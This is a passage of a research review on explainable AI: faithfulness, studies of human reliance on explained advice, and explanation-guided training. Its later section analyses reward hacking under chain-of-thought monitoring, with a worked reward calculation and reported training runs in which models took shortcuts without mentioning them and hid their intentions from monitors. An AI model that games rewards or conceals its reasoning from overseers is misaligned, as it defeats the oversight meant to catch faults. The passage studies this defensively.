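To settle whether a method is faithful enough for a given use, researchers first have to state what users will conclude from it. Suppose a bank wants to tell applicants which single realistic change would raise their score most. It could take 1,000 applicants whose files weren't used to choose the method, record the change each explanation ranks highest, and then run the model on all the permitted changes to see which one raises the score most. If the explanations are right for 930 applicants, but advising everyone to reduce their debt is right for 920, the explanations add almost nothing. They should do clearly better than such a simple rule, and worse if the bank swaps in explanations of a different model. A method that passed these tests would be faithful enough for this advice, on this model and for applicants like these.

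Showing that a chain of thought omits something important is easier than showing that it doesn't. One experiment can reveal an omission, but a high rate of acknowledgement shows only that the model usually mentions the influences researchers thought to plant.

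## Do explanations help people rely on AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong?

On average, people who see an AI's advice with explanations make only slightly better decisions than people who see the advice alone. Even a faithful explanation helps only if people draw the right conclusions from it and act on them, and experiments have found problems at both steps. Some explanations also make people more likely to accept wrong advice.

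### The pooled results

The most useful overview is a meta-analysis by Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which combines the results of 33 experiments from 27 articles. Participants made decisions that researchers could score as right or wrong. Some received an AI's advice with explanations, while others received the advice alone or no help.

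The experiments used different tasks, so Haag expressed each result as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). People with explained advice outperformed people with no help by 0.52 (4,589 participants) but outperformed people with unexplained advice by only 0.09 (7,706 participants), so most of the benefit comes from the advice. On a 100-point test with a standard deviation of 15 points, these advantages would be about 8 points and a little over 1 point.

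Even the pooled advantage of 0.09 for explained over unexplained advice may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Typical flaws were excluding participants after assigning them to groups and leaving the assignment procedure unclear. The advantage was 0.05 in experiments with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk, though the last figure is itself uncertain because it comes from only four experiments. Without those four, the pooled figure falls to 0.07, and chance could plausibly account for it. A higher risk of bias didn't always go with a larger effect, since the low-risk experiments found the larger benefit in the comparison with no help.

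An effect of 0.09 is too small for most single experiments to detect. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding it. With 100 people in each group, the effect would have to be about 0.4 for them to have the same chance. Small studies will therefore often disagree by luck alone, and a single positive or negative result is weak evidence about explanations in general.

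The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, and chance could easily explain the gaps. Individual experiments can show the opposite pattern. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each decided on eight loan applications. Feature-based explanations didn't improve their accuracy compared with the other kinds of AI help. Counterfactuals did, although participants found them harder to understand.

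Context may matter more than the kind of explanation. Chance does not account for about half of the variation between the results that Haag pooled, but most of that half came from five unusual results. Removing those five barely changed the average, which was then 0.10. Explanations thus seem to do very little in most experiments and to help or harm substantially in a few.

DARPA's programme also tested explanations on people, on a larger scale than the experiments in the meta-analysis. Its studies had about 12,700 participants, according to Turek. About 10,800 took part on their own, often online, and researchers guided the other 1,900. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse.

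Turek reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, as appropriate reliance requires, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. The summary gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell how large or frequent this benefit was. Understanding a model can also differ from making good decisions. In one of the programme's studies, radiologists who saw example-based explanations predicted the algorithm's answer better than they identified the patient's condition.

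### Trust without better decisions

Explanations seem to affect trust more than they affect accuracy. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. This is weak by the paper's own scale, on which moderate correlations start at 0.3, although Atf and Lewis call it moderate in the abstract. Explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.19 squared).

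A correlation of 0.19 is still large compared with the effect on performance. If half the people in a study received explanations, it would correspond to a difference in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations, more than four times the 0.09 Haag found for performance. The comparison is rough, because the two meta-analyses cover different studies and not every study of trust compared two such groups. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that researchers can't measure trust as a substitute for measuring the quality of decisions.

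People may feel more confident in a system without changing how they respond to its advice. They may also accept more of its advice, both right and wrong. The user given persuasive explanations in the earlier example did this and ended up with only one more correct answer.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for the psychological reasons. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants made a first judgement, saw the AI's answer and could then change their minds. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The AI was very accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to cause errors that people might notice.

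Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and how competent the AI seemed, and how much responsibility it had for the outcome. The researchers then estimated how these ratings were related to the number of times a participant gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one:

| Route from perceived transparency to accepting wrong advice | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
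| Through giving the AI more responsibility | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent accepted less wrong advice, as supporters of explanations hope. But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with accepting more wrong advice. For example, a loan officer who sees a detailed list of reasons may hold the system more responsible because it seems to have already done the careful work.

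This evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. Matschak and colleagues assigned explanations at random, but they did not vary trust or responsibility and measured both only after the task. Participants who had often followed the AI might have rated it as competent in order to justify that choice. An experiment could test the role of responsibility more directly by telling some randomly chosen participants that they would have to defend their decisions.

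### Fluent answers, sources and contradictions

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked, and these reasons are often persuasive whether or not the answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested how such reasons affect people. The reasons support the answer but don't necessarily describe how the model produced it, so the study tested the effect of persuasive text more than that of faithful explanation.

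The researchers gave 308 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. With each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers with real AI systems and made sure that half of the answers each participant saw were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

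The middle columns of the table show how often participants answered correctly. The last column gives the calculated rate if the AI were right 90% of the time and participants behaved the same way.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | AI right half the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
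| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not help them tell the two cases apart. Explanations also made participants more confident. On a seven-point scale, their confidence rose from 4.55 to 5.26 when the AI was right and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong.

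Sources came closer to producing appropriate reliance, since they made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Sources alone gave the best results with an AI that is right half the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would do better with an explanation as well, because they would accept more of the many right answers, though also more of the few wrong ones. But even the best combination reaches an accuracy of only 74.2%, so people would do better still by copying such an AI every time.

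The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, but language models sometimes cite sources that don't exist or don't support their claims. Such sources might only make a wrong answer look more credible. Several participants wrote that they found an answer more credible simply because it had links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link.

Some wrong answers contained a visible contradiction. Asked about Brazil, Theta answered "yes" but gave the country's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, which had arisen by chance, so other features of those three questions may have contributed to the difference.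 But the result suggests that an interface could help people by pointing out contradictions, and that a smoother explanation that hid them would do harm.

Experts may also judge explanations by the wrong features. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams with 16 AI agents built on language models. In one part of the game, a team agreed on its own answer, saw two AI agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer.

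The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first answers and 59.4% for a randomly chosen agent's. Explanations probably contributed little to this improvement. A researcher who watched recordings of the matches found that teams mostly followed the two agents when they agreed (54.8% of decisions) or relied on their own knowledge (35.0%). They relied on the agents' explanations in only 4.4% of decisions.

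Gor and colleagues then compared what predicted that an answer was right with what predicted that teams would choose it. A language model's rating of how well an explanation showed understanding of the question predicted correctness well. Teams tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or resembled the question's wording. References to specific evidence in the question were among the best predictors of both correctness and teams' choices. The study was observational, so it doesn't show that adding such references would improve decisions. Rewarding a model for them might just teach it to cite evidence for wrong answers.

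### Seeing answers that aren't there

People also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person studied three explanations of one applicant's score and answered four questions about each. No single explanation contained the answers to all four.

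Participants rarely said that the information was missing. One saw from a feature attribution that three facts had lowered the score, and concluded that the values of those facts were too low and should be raised. But whether raising a value would raise the score can't be inferred from a negative attribution, as the earlier example of the two debt-ratio models showed. Other participants assumed that the facts in a counterfactual had mattered most in the original decision, although the search for a small change may have picked them for other reasons.

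In a larger online experiment with 316 people, participants could answer "cannot tell from this explanation". Those who saw a feature attribution without further help correctly answered 67.6% of the questions that could be answered from the explanation, but recognised only 28.7% of the others as unanswerable. A second group, who saw curves showing how the score would change if one fact about the applicant changed, recognised only 16.4% of the questions that couldn't be answered from the curves.

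Showing several explanations together didn't solve the problem in the interviews. One participant misread the curves as a ranking of the most important facts, then took a feature attribution that seemed to agree as confirmation. The researchers had more success with a chatbot that told users when their question went beyond the explanation and then showed them one that could answer it. In a later test without the chatbot, people who had used it recognised 65.7% of the questions that attributions couldn't answer and 60.6% of those that curves couldn't answer.

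People's understanding seems to have improved, because they got more of the answerable questions right. If the chatbot had only taught them to choose "cannot tell" more often, they should have got more of those questions wrong. Xuan and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement led to better decisions about the AI's advice.

### Learning whether the advice was right

In most experiments, people have little chance to learn how to use explanations. The reasons for a decision don't show how often a model is wrong, so a loan officer, for example, would also have to see how some of the model's decisions turned out.

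*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. The typical study had 30 tasks, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition.

The reanalysis applies a stricter standard than Haag's by comparing people using AI with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. Suppose people are right 60% of the time alone, 75% with the AI's advice and 76% when that advice is explained, while the AI alone is right 80% of the time. The explanations helped by Haag's standard, but people with explained advice still do worse than the AI alone.

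When people using AI got explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (effect size −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (0.30), but this estimate rests on only 24 results, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This pattern would make sense if people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations go with mistakes.

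The pattern could also have another cause, because none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random. Researchers who provided feedback may have chosen tasks on which people and AI work well together. Berger and colleagues checked a dozen other characteristics of the studies, one at a time, and the direction of the effects did not change. They still describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

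The quiz players offer some evidence that people can learn when to rely on AI. They could see during the tournament which agents gave right answers, and when their two agents disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0%. But a quiz reveals the right answer within a minute, while a bank waits years to find out whether a borrower repays, so its officers would need to practise on old applications.

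### Why the gains are small

Four explanations of the weak results compete, and each recommends a different remedy.

The explanations may contain too little useful information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI judges 80 of 100 loan applicants correctly and an officer working alone judges 60 correctly. The AI's reasons look odd in 10 of the 20 cases where it is wrong, but also in 8 of the 80 where it is right. If the officer overrules the AI only in these 18 cases, and is as accurate on them as usual, the officer will get about 11 right where the AI would have got 8. Perfect use of the explanations therefore raises the total only from 80 to about 83, and real users will gain less. Berger and colleagues report an argument by Hullman and colleagues that many experiments don't give even an ideally rational participant enough information to find the correct answer. It makes little sense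 to blame participants for a poor result before working out how well they could have done.

Inattention may be part of the problem, but it can't be all of it. Many participants in online experiments want to finish quickly, and most of those who could have checked Theta's sources never did. But the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed spent two minutes on each explanation and discussed their reasoning aloud, and they still misread the explanations. Cau and Spano also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were no more accurate on the loan task than people who don't. This is weaker evidence, because someone who enjoys thinking may still not concentrate on a stranger's loan application.

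Third, people may pay attention but find that checking isn't worth the trouble. Kim and colleagues paid participants $3.75, or about $14.70 an hour, whatever they answered. Participants who opened a source spent about one minute longer on the question and were right 60.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for those who didn't. At that rate of pay, the extra minute was worth about 25 cents. Even if opening the source caused the whole difference in accuracy, a correct answer would have to be worth about $2.30 to justify the extra minute. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so it was sensible to ignore the sources.

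This account also explains why the contradictions helped, since anyone could spot them without opening a link. It fits Fok and Weld's example of the maze, where a drawn path saves people the work of searching for one. It fits DARPA's finding about difficult tasks, because an explanation saves little effort on a task people can easily do themselves. But it can't explain why people misunderstand explanations they have taken the time to study.

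The fourth possibility is that researchers have measured the wrong thing. Average accuracy can hide changes in reliance, and it doesn't measure other benefits, such as faster decisions or better judgement on later cases without AI. Haag had to leave out the experiments most likely to show learning, in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task. However, better measures won't necessarily show that explanations work. When Kim and colleagues analysed cases with right and wrong advice separately, they found a harm that the average had hidden.

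The evidence supports a mixture of these accounts. The effort of checking seems to best explain behaviour in online experiments, where mistakes have little or no consequence for participants. In lending and medicine, people have better reasons to check but often can't, so a lack of useful information is probably the greater obstacle.

### An experiment to separate the accounts

A bank could test all four with old loan applications whose outcomes it already knows. Before starting, it would train a program to predict from each explanation whether the AI's advice was wrong, and test the program on applications it hadn't seen. If the program did no better with the explanations than with the AI's confidence score alone, the bank would have no reason to expect its officers to do better. The bank could also prepare a second set of explanations that had helped the program predict more accurately.

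The bank would then assign loan officers at random to receive no explanations, the ordinary ones or the more informative ones. Within each of these groups, it would make further random changes. Some officers would have to answer a question about the explanation before deciding. Others would get the relevant bank statement next to each reason, instead of having to search for it. The accounts predict different results:

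| Account | What should improve decisions |
|---|---|
| Too little information | The more informative explanations, without any other change |
| Inattention | The question about the explanation |
| Costly checking | The bank statement next to each reason |
| Wrong measure | The ordinary explanations already help, but average accuracy doesn't show it |

To test the last account, the bank would record how often officers accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, how long they take, and how well they later decide without AI. It should also give a randomly chosen half of the officers feedback on each decision, because none of the studies Berger and colleagues collected assigned feedback at random.

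Such an experiment would have to be large. To find out whether, for example, the attached statements increase the benefit of explanations by 0.3 standard deviations, the bank would need about 350 officers in each of four groups, which would receive explanations, the statements, both or neither. Few banks could spare 1,400 loan officers, so either several banks would have to work together or each officer would have to decide many cases under different conditions. The second option needs fewer people, but officers may apply what they learned from good explanations to the cases without them.

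## Do corrections guided by explanations improve models?

In *explanation-guided training*, developers change a model by correcting or penalising the reasons shown in its explanations. This has worked well in experiments where researchers planted a false cue and so knew exactly where it was. Gains on more ordinary tasks have been smaller, and it is often unclear whether the explanations caused them. The training can also improve a model's explanations without changing its behaviour much.

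### Penalising a wrong reason

Take the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. Explanation-guided training could repair it like this:

1. The classifier labels a photograph "horse", and an explanation method highlights the tag.
2. A person marks the tag as irrelevant.
3. The training program adds a penalty that grows with the tag's influence on the output.
4. The program adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce its errors and the penalty together.

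Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, express this as a loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

loss = sum over examples of −log(probability of the right answer)

+ λ₁ × sum over examples and inputs of (*A* × slope)²

+ λ₂ × sum of the squared parameters

The first line penalises wrong or low-confidence answers, as in ordinary training. In the second line, *A* is 1 for every input that a person has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest, so only marked inputs add to the penalty. The slope measures how quickly the sum of the log probabilities of all possible answers changes as an input changes. The third line is a standard penalty on large parameters. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the penalties in the second and third lines.

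Suppose a photograph shows a horse (*H* = 1) and a tag (*T* = 1). One classifier computes the score *H* + 2*T* = 3, which gives "horse" a probability of 95.3%. Another ignores the tag and computes 2.5*H* = 2.5, which gives 92.4%. For simple classifiers like these, the slope for an input is its weight × (1 − 2 × probability). The first classifier's slope for the tag is therefore 2 × (1 − 1.906), or about −1.81, and its square is 3.28. With λ₁ = 0.03 and λ₂ = 0.001, the losses are:

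| Part of the loss | Uses the tag | Ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 0.049 | 0.079 |
| Right reasons | 0.098 | 0 |
| Small parameters | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Total | 0.152 | 0.085 |

Without the penalty in the middle row, training would favor the classifier that uses the tag, because it assigns a higher probability to the right answer. With the penalty, training favors the other classifier.

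Developers usually choose settings such as λ₁ by measuring accuracy on examples held back from training. If the held-back photographs have the same tags, the most accurate setting may be the one that lets the classifier use the tags. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two parts of the loss are about equal. If λ₁ is far too high, the right answers barely affect training and the model does no better than guessing.

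The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit. In the test images, the shade was random. A network that normally got 96% of test digits right got only 55% right after training on images with these squares. When they marked the squares as irrelevant and trained with the penalty, accuracy returned to its normal level.

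The researchers could use a program to mark every square. For natural photographs, a person may have to outline the irrelevant area by hand, though perhaps not in many of them. In an artificial task that two rules solved equally well, Ross and colleagues could make a network switch rules by marking only 50 images, 0.2% of the data, provided that every small batch of training images included some of them.

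They also propose a method for cases where nobody knows the right reason. It trains a model, marks the inputs with the largest slopes as forbidden, and trains another model to work without relying on them. Repeating this produces several models that use different evidence, and an expert can choose between them. With the grey squares, one repetition restored normal accuracy. By the last repetition, some models had started using the squares again.

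### Correcting a model step by step

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) put the person inside the training process. Their method, CAIPI, repeats a loop:

1. Choose an unlabelled example, usually one the model is unsure about.
2. Show the person the example, the model's answer and an explanation of it.
3. Collect the person's corrections.
4. Turn the corrections into new training examples and retrain the model.

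If the model's answer and reason are both right, the person does nothing. If the answer is wrong, the person supplies the right one. If the answer is right but the reason is wrong, ordinary training would accept the answer, but here the person marks the parts of the example that shouldn't have affected it.

CAIPI then makes *counterexamples*. For a horse photograph with a tag, these would be copies with random pixels in place of the tag, still labelled "horse". The classifier can't use the tag to classify these copies correctly, so it has to use something else. This method works with any type of model and any explanation method that identifies parts of the input, whereas the penalty of Ross and colleagues requires a model whose slopes a program can calculate.

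Teso and Kersting tested CAIPI's counterexamples on photographs of clothing with a misleading patch in one corner. A network trained without corrections identified 48% of the test images correctly. Adding one counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, while the penalty of Ross and colleagues reached 85%. With more counterexamples, CAIPI did slightly better than the penalty.

Counterexamples work better for some models than for others. In a task where two rules always gave the same answer, one common type of classifier hardly changed in response to them, because it could keep combining both rules. Another type, which favours using few inputs, moved towards the rule the researchers wanted.

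In all these tests, a program supplied the corrections and never made a mistake. Real people may overlook a wrong reason or mark a useful one as irrelevant. Teso and Kersting had 17 students watch a model learn a rule about black-and-white images of nine pixels, but the students couldn't correct it. The share who thought it had learned the right rule was 35% without explanations, 65% with explanations that came to match the rule, and 12% with explanations that never matched it. People can therefore notice a wrong reason in such small images, which is much easier than noticing one on an X-ray.

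### Data, weights and advice in words

Developers can also act on an explanation by correcting the data, such as the bank's missing debt ratios, and retraining the model. This doesn't require putting the explanation into the training program.

*Influence functions* help with this kind of repair. They estimate how a model's output would change if a particular training example had counted for less. Orgad and colleagues describe work that used them to find mislabelled examples. In a robotics project, researchers used them to remove harmful demonstrations, and the robot achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data.

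Retraining a large model is expensive and can introduce new faults, so some researchers edit its weights instead. Suppose one layer of a language model multiplies an internal signal *k* for "Eiffel Tower" by a table of weights *W*, and the result stands for "Paris". To get a different result *v*, an editor can replace *W* with

*W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k* · *k*)

In this formula, *k*ᵀ is *k* written as a row. For example, if *k* is (1, 0) and *W* has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), the layer produces (2, 0). To make it produce (0, 2), the formula changes the rows to (0, 1) and (2, 1). An unrelated signal (0, 1) still produces (1, 1). But the output for a signal that partly overlaps with *k*, such as (0.5, 0.87), changes from (1.87, 0.87) to (0.87, 1.87). Many concepts in language models have overlapping directions, so an edit to one fact can disturb others. Orgad and colleagues consider such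 targeted repairs promising but not yet fully practical.

Steering changes a model's activity instead of its weights, so developers can switch it off. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used it only to test the model. To use it as a repair, developers would have to leave it on during ordinary use, where any side effects would affect users.

People can also correct some systems in ordinary language. In DARPA's programme, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built a self-driving system that accepts written rules as advice. Turek calls such "advisable" systems the counterpart of explainable ones, because they take in explanations and change their behaviour. He reports that advice made the driving safer and increased users' trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved, but gives no figures. People can advise a language model simply by adding a sentence to its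 instructions, though the model may not follow it.

### Gains without human correction

Several methods use explanations to improve results automatically. *Guided Zoom*, also from Berkeley, helps an image classifier choose between similar classes, such as two variants of an aircraft. It compares the parts of the image behind the classifier's decision with the evidence the classifier used for that class in training, and changes the answer if they don't match. Turek gives these accuracies:

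| Images | Conventional network | Guided Zoom | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% | 15% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% | 11% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% | 11% |

These gains on real photographs are useful, but they don't show how much the explanations contributed, because Guided Zoom makes a second pass over the image and the conventional network doesn't. A fairer comparison would give the network a second pass over parts of the image chosen without an explanation. Guided Zoom corrects individual answers but doesn't change the underlying classifier, so any fault in the classifier remains.

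*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the classifier itself. A model may recognise a swan only by its head, although the neck or wings would be enough. The method finds the regions whose removal would push the model towards a wrong answer, such as "coot" for a goose, then covers them and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. With one widely used model, accuracy rose by 5.70% on ImageNet and by 18.04% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same kinds of objects. The larger gain on unfamiliar images is consistent with the model having learned to use more of the object.

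*IMPACTX* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2025) adds a second branch to a classifier and trains it to reproduce SHAP explanations for the correct answers. The classifier then uses what this branch has learned. Accuracy improved for all three models tested, on all three image collections. However, the baseline models had no second branch, so the larger network may explain part of the improvement. Training the branch on explanations shuffled between images would show whether the content of the explanations matters.

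### Healthcare professionals and photographs of people

Studies in which people do the correcting are rarer. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes one by Bhattacharya and colleagues, in which 70 healthcare professionals used a system called EXMOS to improve a medical prediction model by editing its training data and retraining it. One group saw information about the data, such as its distribution and quality problems. Another saw which features influenced the model's predictions, along with simple rules that approximated its behaviour, and a third saw both kinds of information.

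The models improved most in the group that saw both information about the data and the model's reasons, followed by the group that saw only information about the data. This suggests that people repairing data need both, although according to Kenny and colleagues, the differences between the groups were small. Every group saw some kind of explanation, so the study can't show whether explanations are better than none. Healthcare professionals might have found many of the same errors just by looking through the records.

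*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers labelled 1,830 photographs of people as male or female. Classifiers for this task often rely on stereotypical objects or settings in the background. The researchers simulated feedback by marking everything outside each person's outline as irrelevant. They ran 22 experiments with CAIPI, the penalty of Ross and colleagues, and a combination of the two.

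The explanations mostly changed as intended. The share of importance that fell on the background dropped from 74% without corrections to 49% in the best run. But accuracy usually fell. The uncorrected classifier was right 74.58% of the time. Only 2 of the 22 corrected versions did better, and the better one reached 75.42%. That is a gain of about two photographs on a test set of 257, which could easily be luck. The version whose explanations overlapped best with the person's outline was right only 66.10% of the time.

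Satriani and colleagues also found that most corrected versions divided their mistakes more evenly between men and women, which they take as a sign of greater fairness. In the version with the best overlap, the share of mistakes that concerned women fell from 53.8% to 52.0%. But that version made more mistakes overall, and the number concerning women would have risen from about 35 to 45, so the more even split is of little benefit when the classifier is worse for both men and women.

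Accuracy could have fallen even if the corrections worked. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, so they probably contained the same stereotypes. A classifier that stops using a misleading cue will then score worse, just as a corrected pneumonia model can score worse on the old hospital data. Testing on photographs in which the usual backgrounds were swapped between men and women would have shown more clearly whether the corrections worked. The outlines also included clothing, so the feedback couldn't discourage stereotypes about clothes.

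### When a prompt works better

Repairs based on a language model's internals compete with very simple alternatives. A developer who wants a model to stop flattering users can tell it to stop in the prompt, or train it further on examples of frank answers. Both often beat interpretability methods in the 2025 AxBench benchmark. Prompting also takes little effort and doesn't require access to the model's weights.

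This is strong evidence against using interpretability methods as the default way to control a language model. It is weaker evidence about repairs in general, because a developer can only write a prompt to correct a fault they know about. An explanation may still be useful if it leads to a good prompt. For example, once a developer knows that a function's misleading input names confuse a model, they can rename the inputs instead of editing weights.

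### Changing the explanation and keeping the behaviour

Ross and colleagues explicitly assume that if explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, forcing them to match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge. But training only adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, and some adjustments may reduce the penalty on its explanations without making the model depend less on inputs it is meant to ignore.

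A classifier can avoid a penalty on slopes and still rely on the feature it was meant to ignore. Suppose it adds 5 to the "horse" score when a tag is present (*T* = 1) and nothing when the tag is absent (*T* = 0). If the score rises steadily between these values, the slope is 5 and the penalty is large. If the score is flat near 0 and near 1 but jumps at 0.5, the slope is zero for every real photograph. The penalty is then zero and an explanation based on slopes shows no reliance on the tag, but removing the tag still lowers the score by 5.

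This doesn't always happen, since accuracy on the test images did recover for the digits with grey squares. The danger is probably greater for a language model's written reasoning, because the model can often do something without mentioning it there.

A simple calculation shows how a penalty can encourage this. Suppose a model that writes software earns 0.6 points on average for honest work and 1 point for a shortcut that only appears to solve the task (the numbers are invented). A monitor reads its reasoning and deducts 3 points for any shortcut it notices. It notices 90% of shortcuts that the model discusses openly and 10% of those it doesn't mention:

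| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, openly discussed | 1 − 3 × 0.9 = −1.7 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7 |

Open and silent shortcuts earn the same reward without the monitor. With the monitor, training will discourage open shortcuts, but silent ones still earn slightly more reward than honest work. The monitor would have to detect more than about 13% of silent shortcuts for honest work to earn the most.

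Google came across something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

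The 61% fall is in words, so it overstates the drop in openly discussed shortcuts. If shortcuts increased by 26%, as the signs of them did, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Openly discussed shortcuts would then have fallen only from 89 to 80, while silent ones rose from 11 to 46. A developer who monitored only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the frequency of these words stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the change in wording. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty also caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as the model learned what earned rewards. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

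Developers can do such training by accident even when they mean to avoid it. According to the forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed a model's reasoning to the training signal in around 8% of training episodes, which was at least the company's second independent accident of this kind. The post warns that this makes the model's reasoning less reliable as evidence of its intentions.

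### The case for training on internal signals

Never using such signals in training also has a drawback. If an internal signal reveals a fault that ordinary tests miss, developers would like to remove the fault, but they couldn't train on the signal to do so.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) offers some support for using these signals. In the study, a weaker model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning of agents that wrote software and looked for shortcuts. This could work far better than monitoring only the agents' actions and outputs. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the agents' reward. With light training, the agents became more capable and better aligned, but with heavier training they learned to hide their intentions and kept taking shortcuts. A little of this training may therefore help, but developers need some way other than the monitor to tell when they have done too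 much.

A better argument is that developers can use an explanation without rewarding the model for producing a better-looking one. Chen and colleagues' method uses explanations to decide which part of an image to cover, but the loss measures only whether the model then gives the right answer, so a better-looking heat map does not in itself lower the loss. CAIPI's counterexamples work the same way. Ross and colleagues' penalty, by contrast, acts directly on the explanation, as Google's accidental penalty did.

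Developers can also work on a model's internal activity without scoring it. Orgad and colleagues cite *latent adversarial training*, which disturbs that activity during training so the model learns to behave well anyway. Researchers have used it to remove backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, without needing an input that contains the trigger. The method can therefore help with faults that testers don't know how to provoke.

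Amodei's warning about using a scan too often to guide training applies even if the loss doesn't include the explanations. A sensible precaution is to keep at least one inspection method out of training entirely, and to stop if its results begin to contradict those of the method used in training.

### What would count as a real repair

Suppose a hospital discovers that its X-ray model relies on a tag, and developers use explanations to correct the model. The table shows possible results, with invented numbers. The third column gives the share of answers that change when someone adds or removes the tag.

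| Model | Accuracy at the old hospital | Accuracy at a new hospital | Answers that depend on the tag | Heat maps highlight the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 71% | 38% | Often |
| Only the explanations changed | 94% | 71% | 37% | Never |
| Repaired with explanations | 90% | 85% | 2% | Never |
| Repaired without explanations | 90% | 84% | 3% | Rarely |

The heat maps can't show whether the model has stopped using the tag or whether they have only stopped highlighting it, and a model that still uses the tag will be more accurate at the old hospital. To find out, the hospital needs to test the model on X-rays from somewhere the tag doesn't predict the answer. It also needs to edit the tag and see whether the model's answers change. Neither test uses an explanation, so a model can't pass just by learning to produce good explanations.

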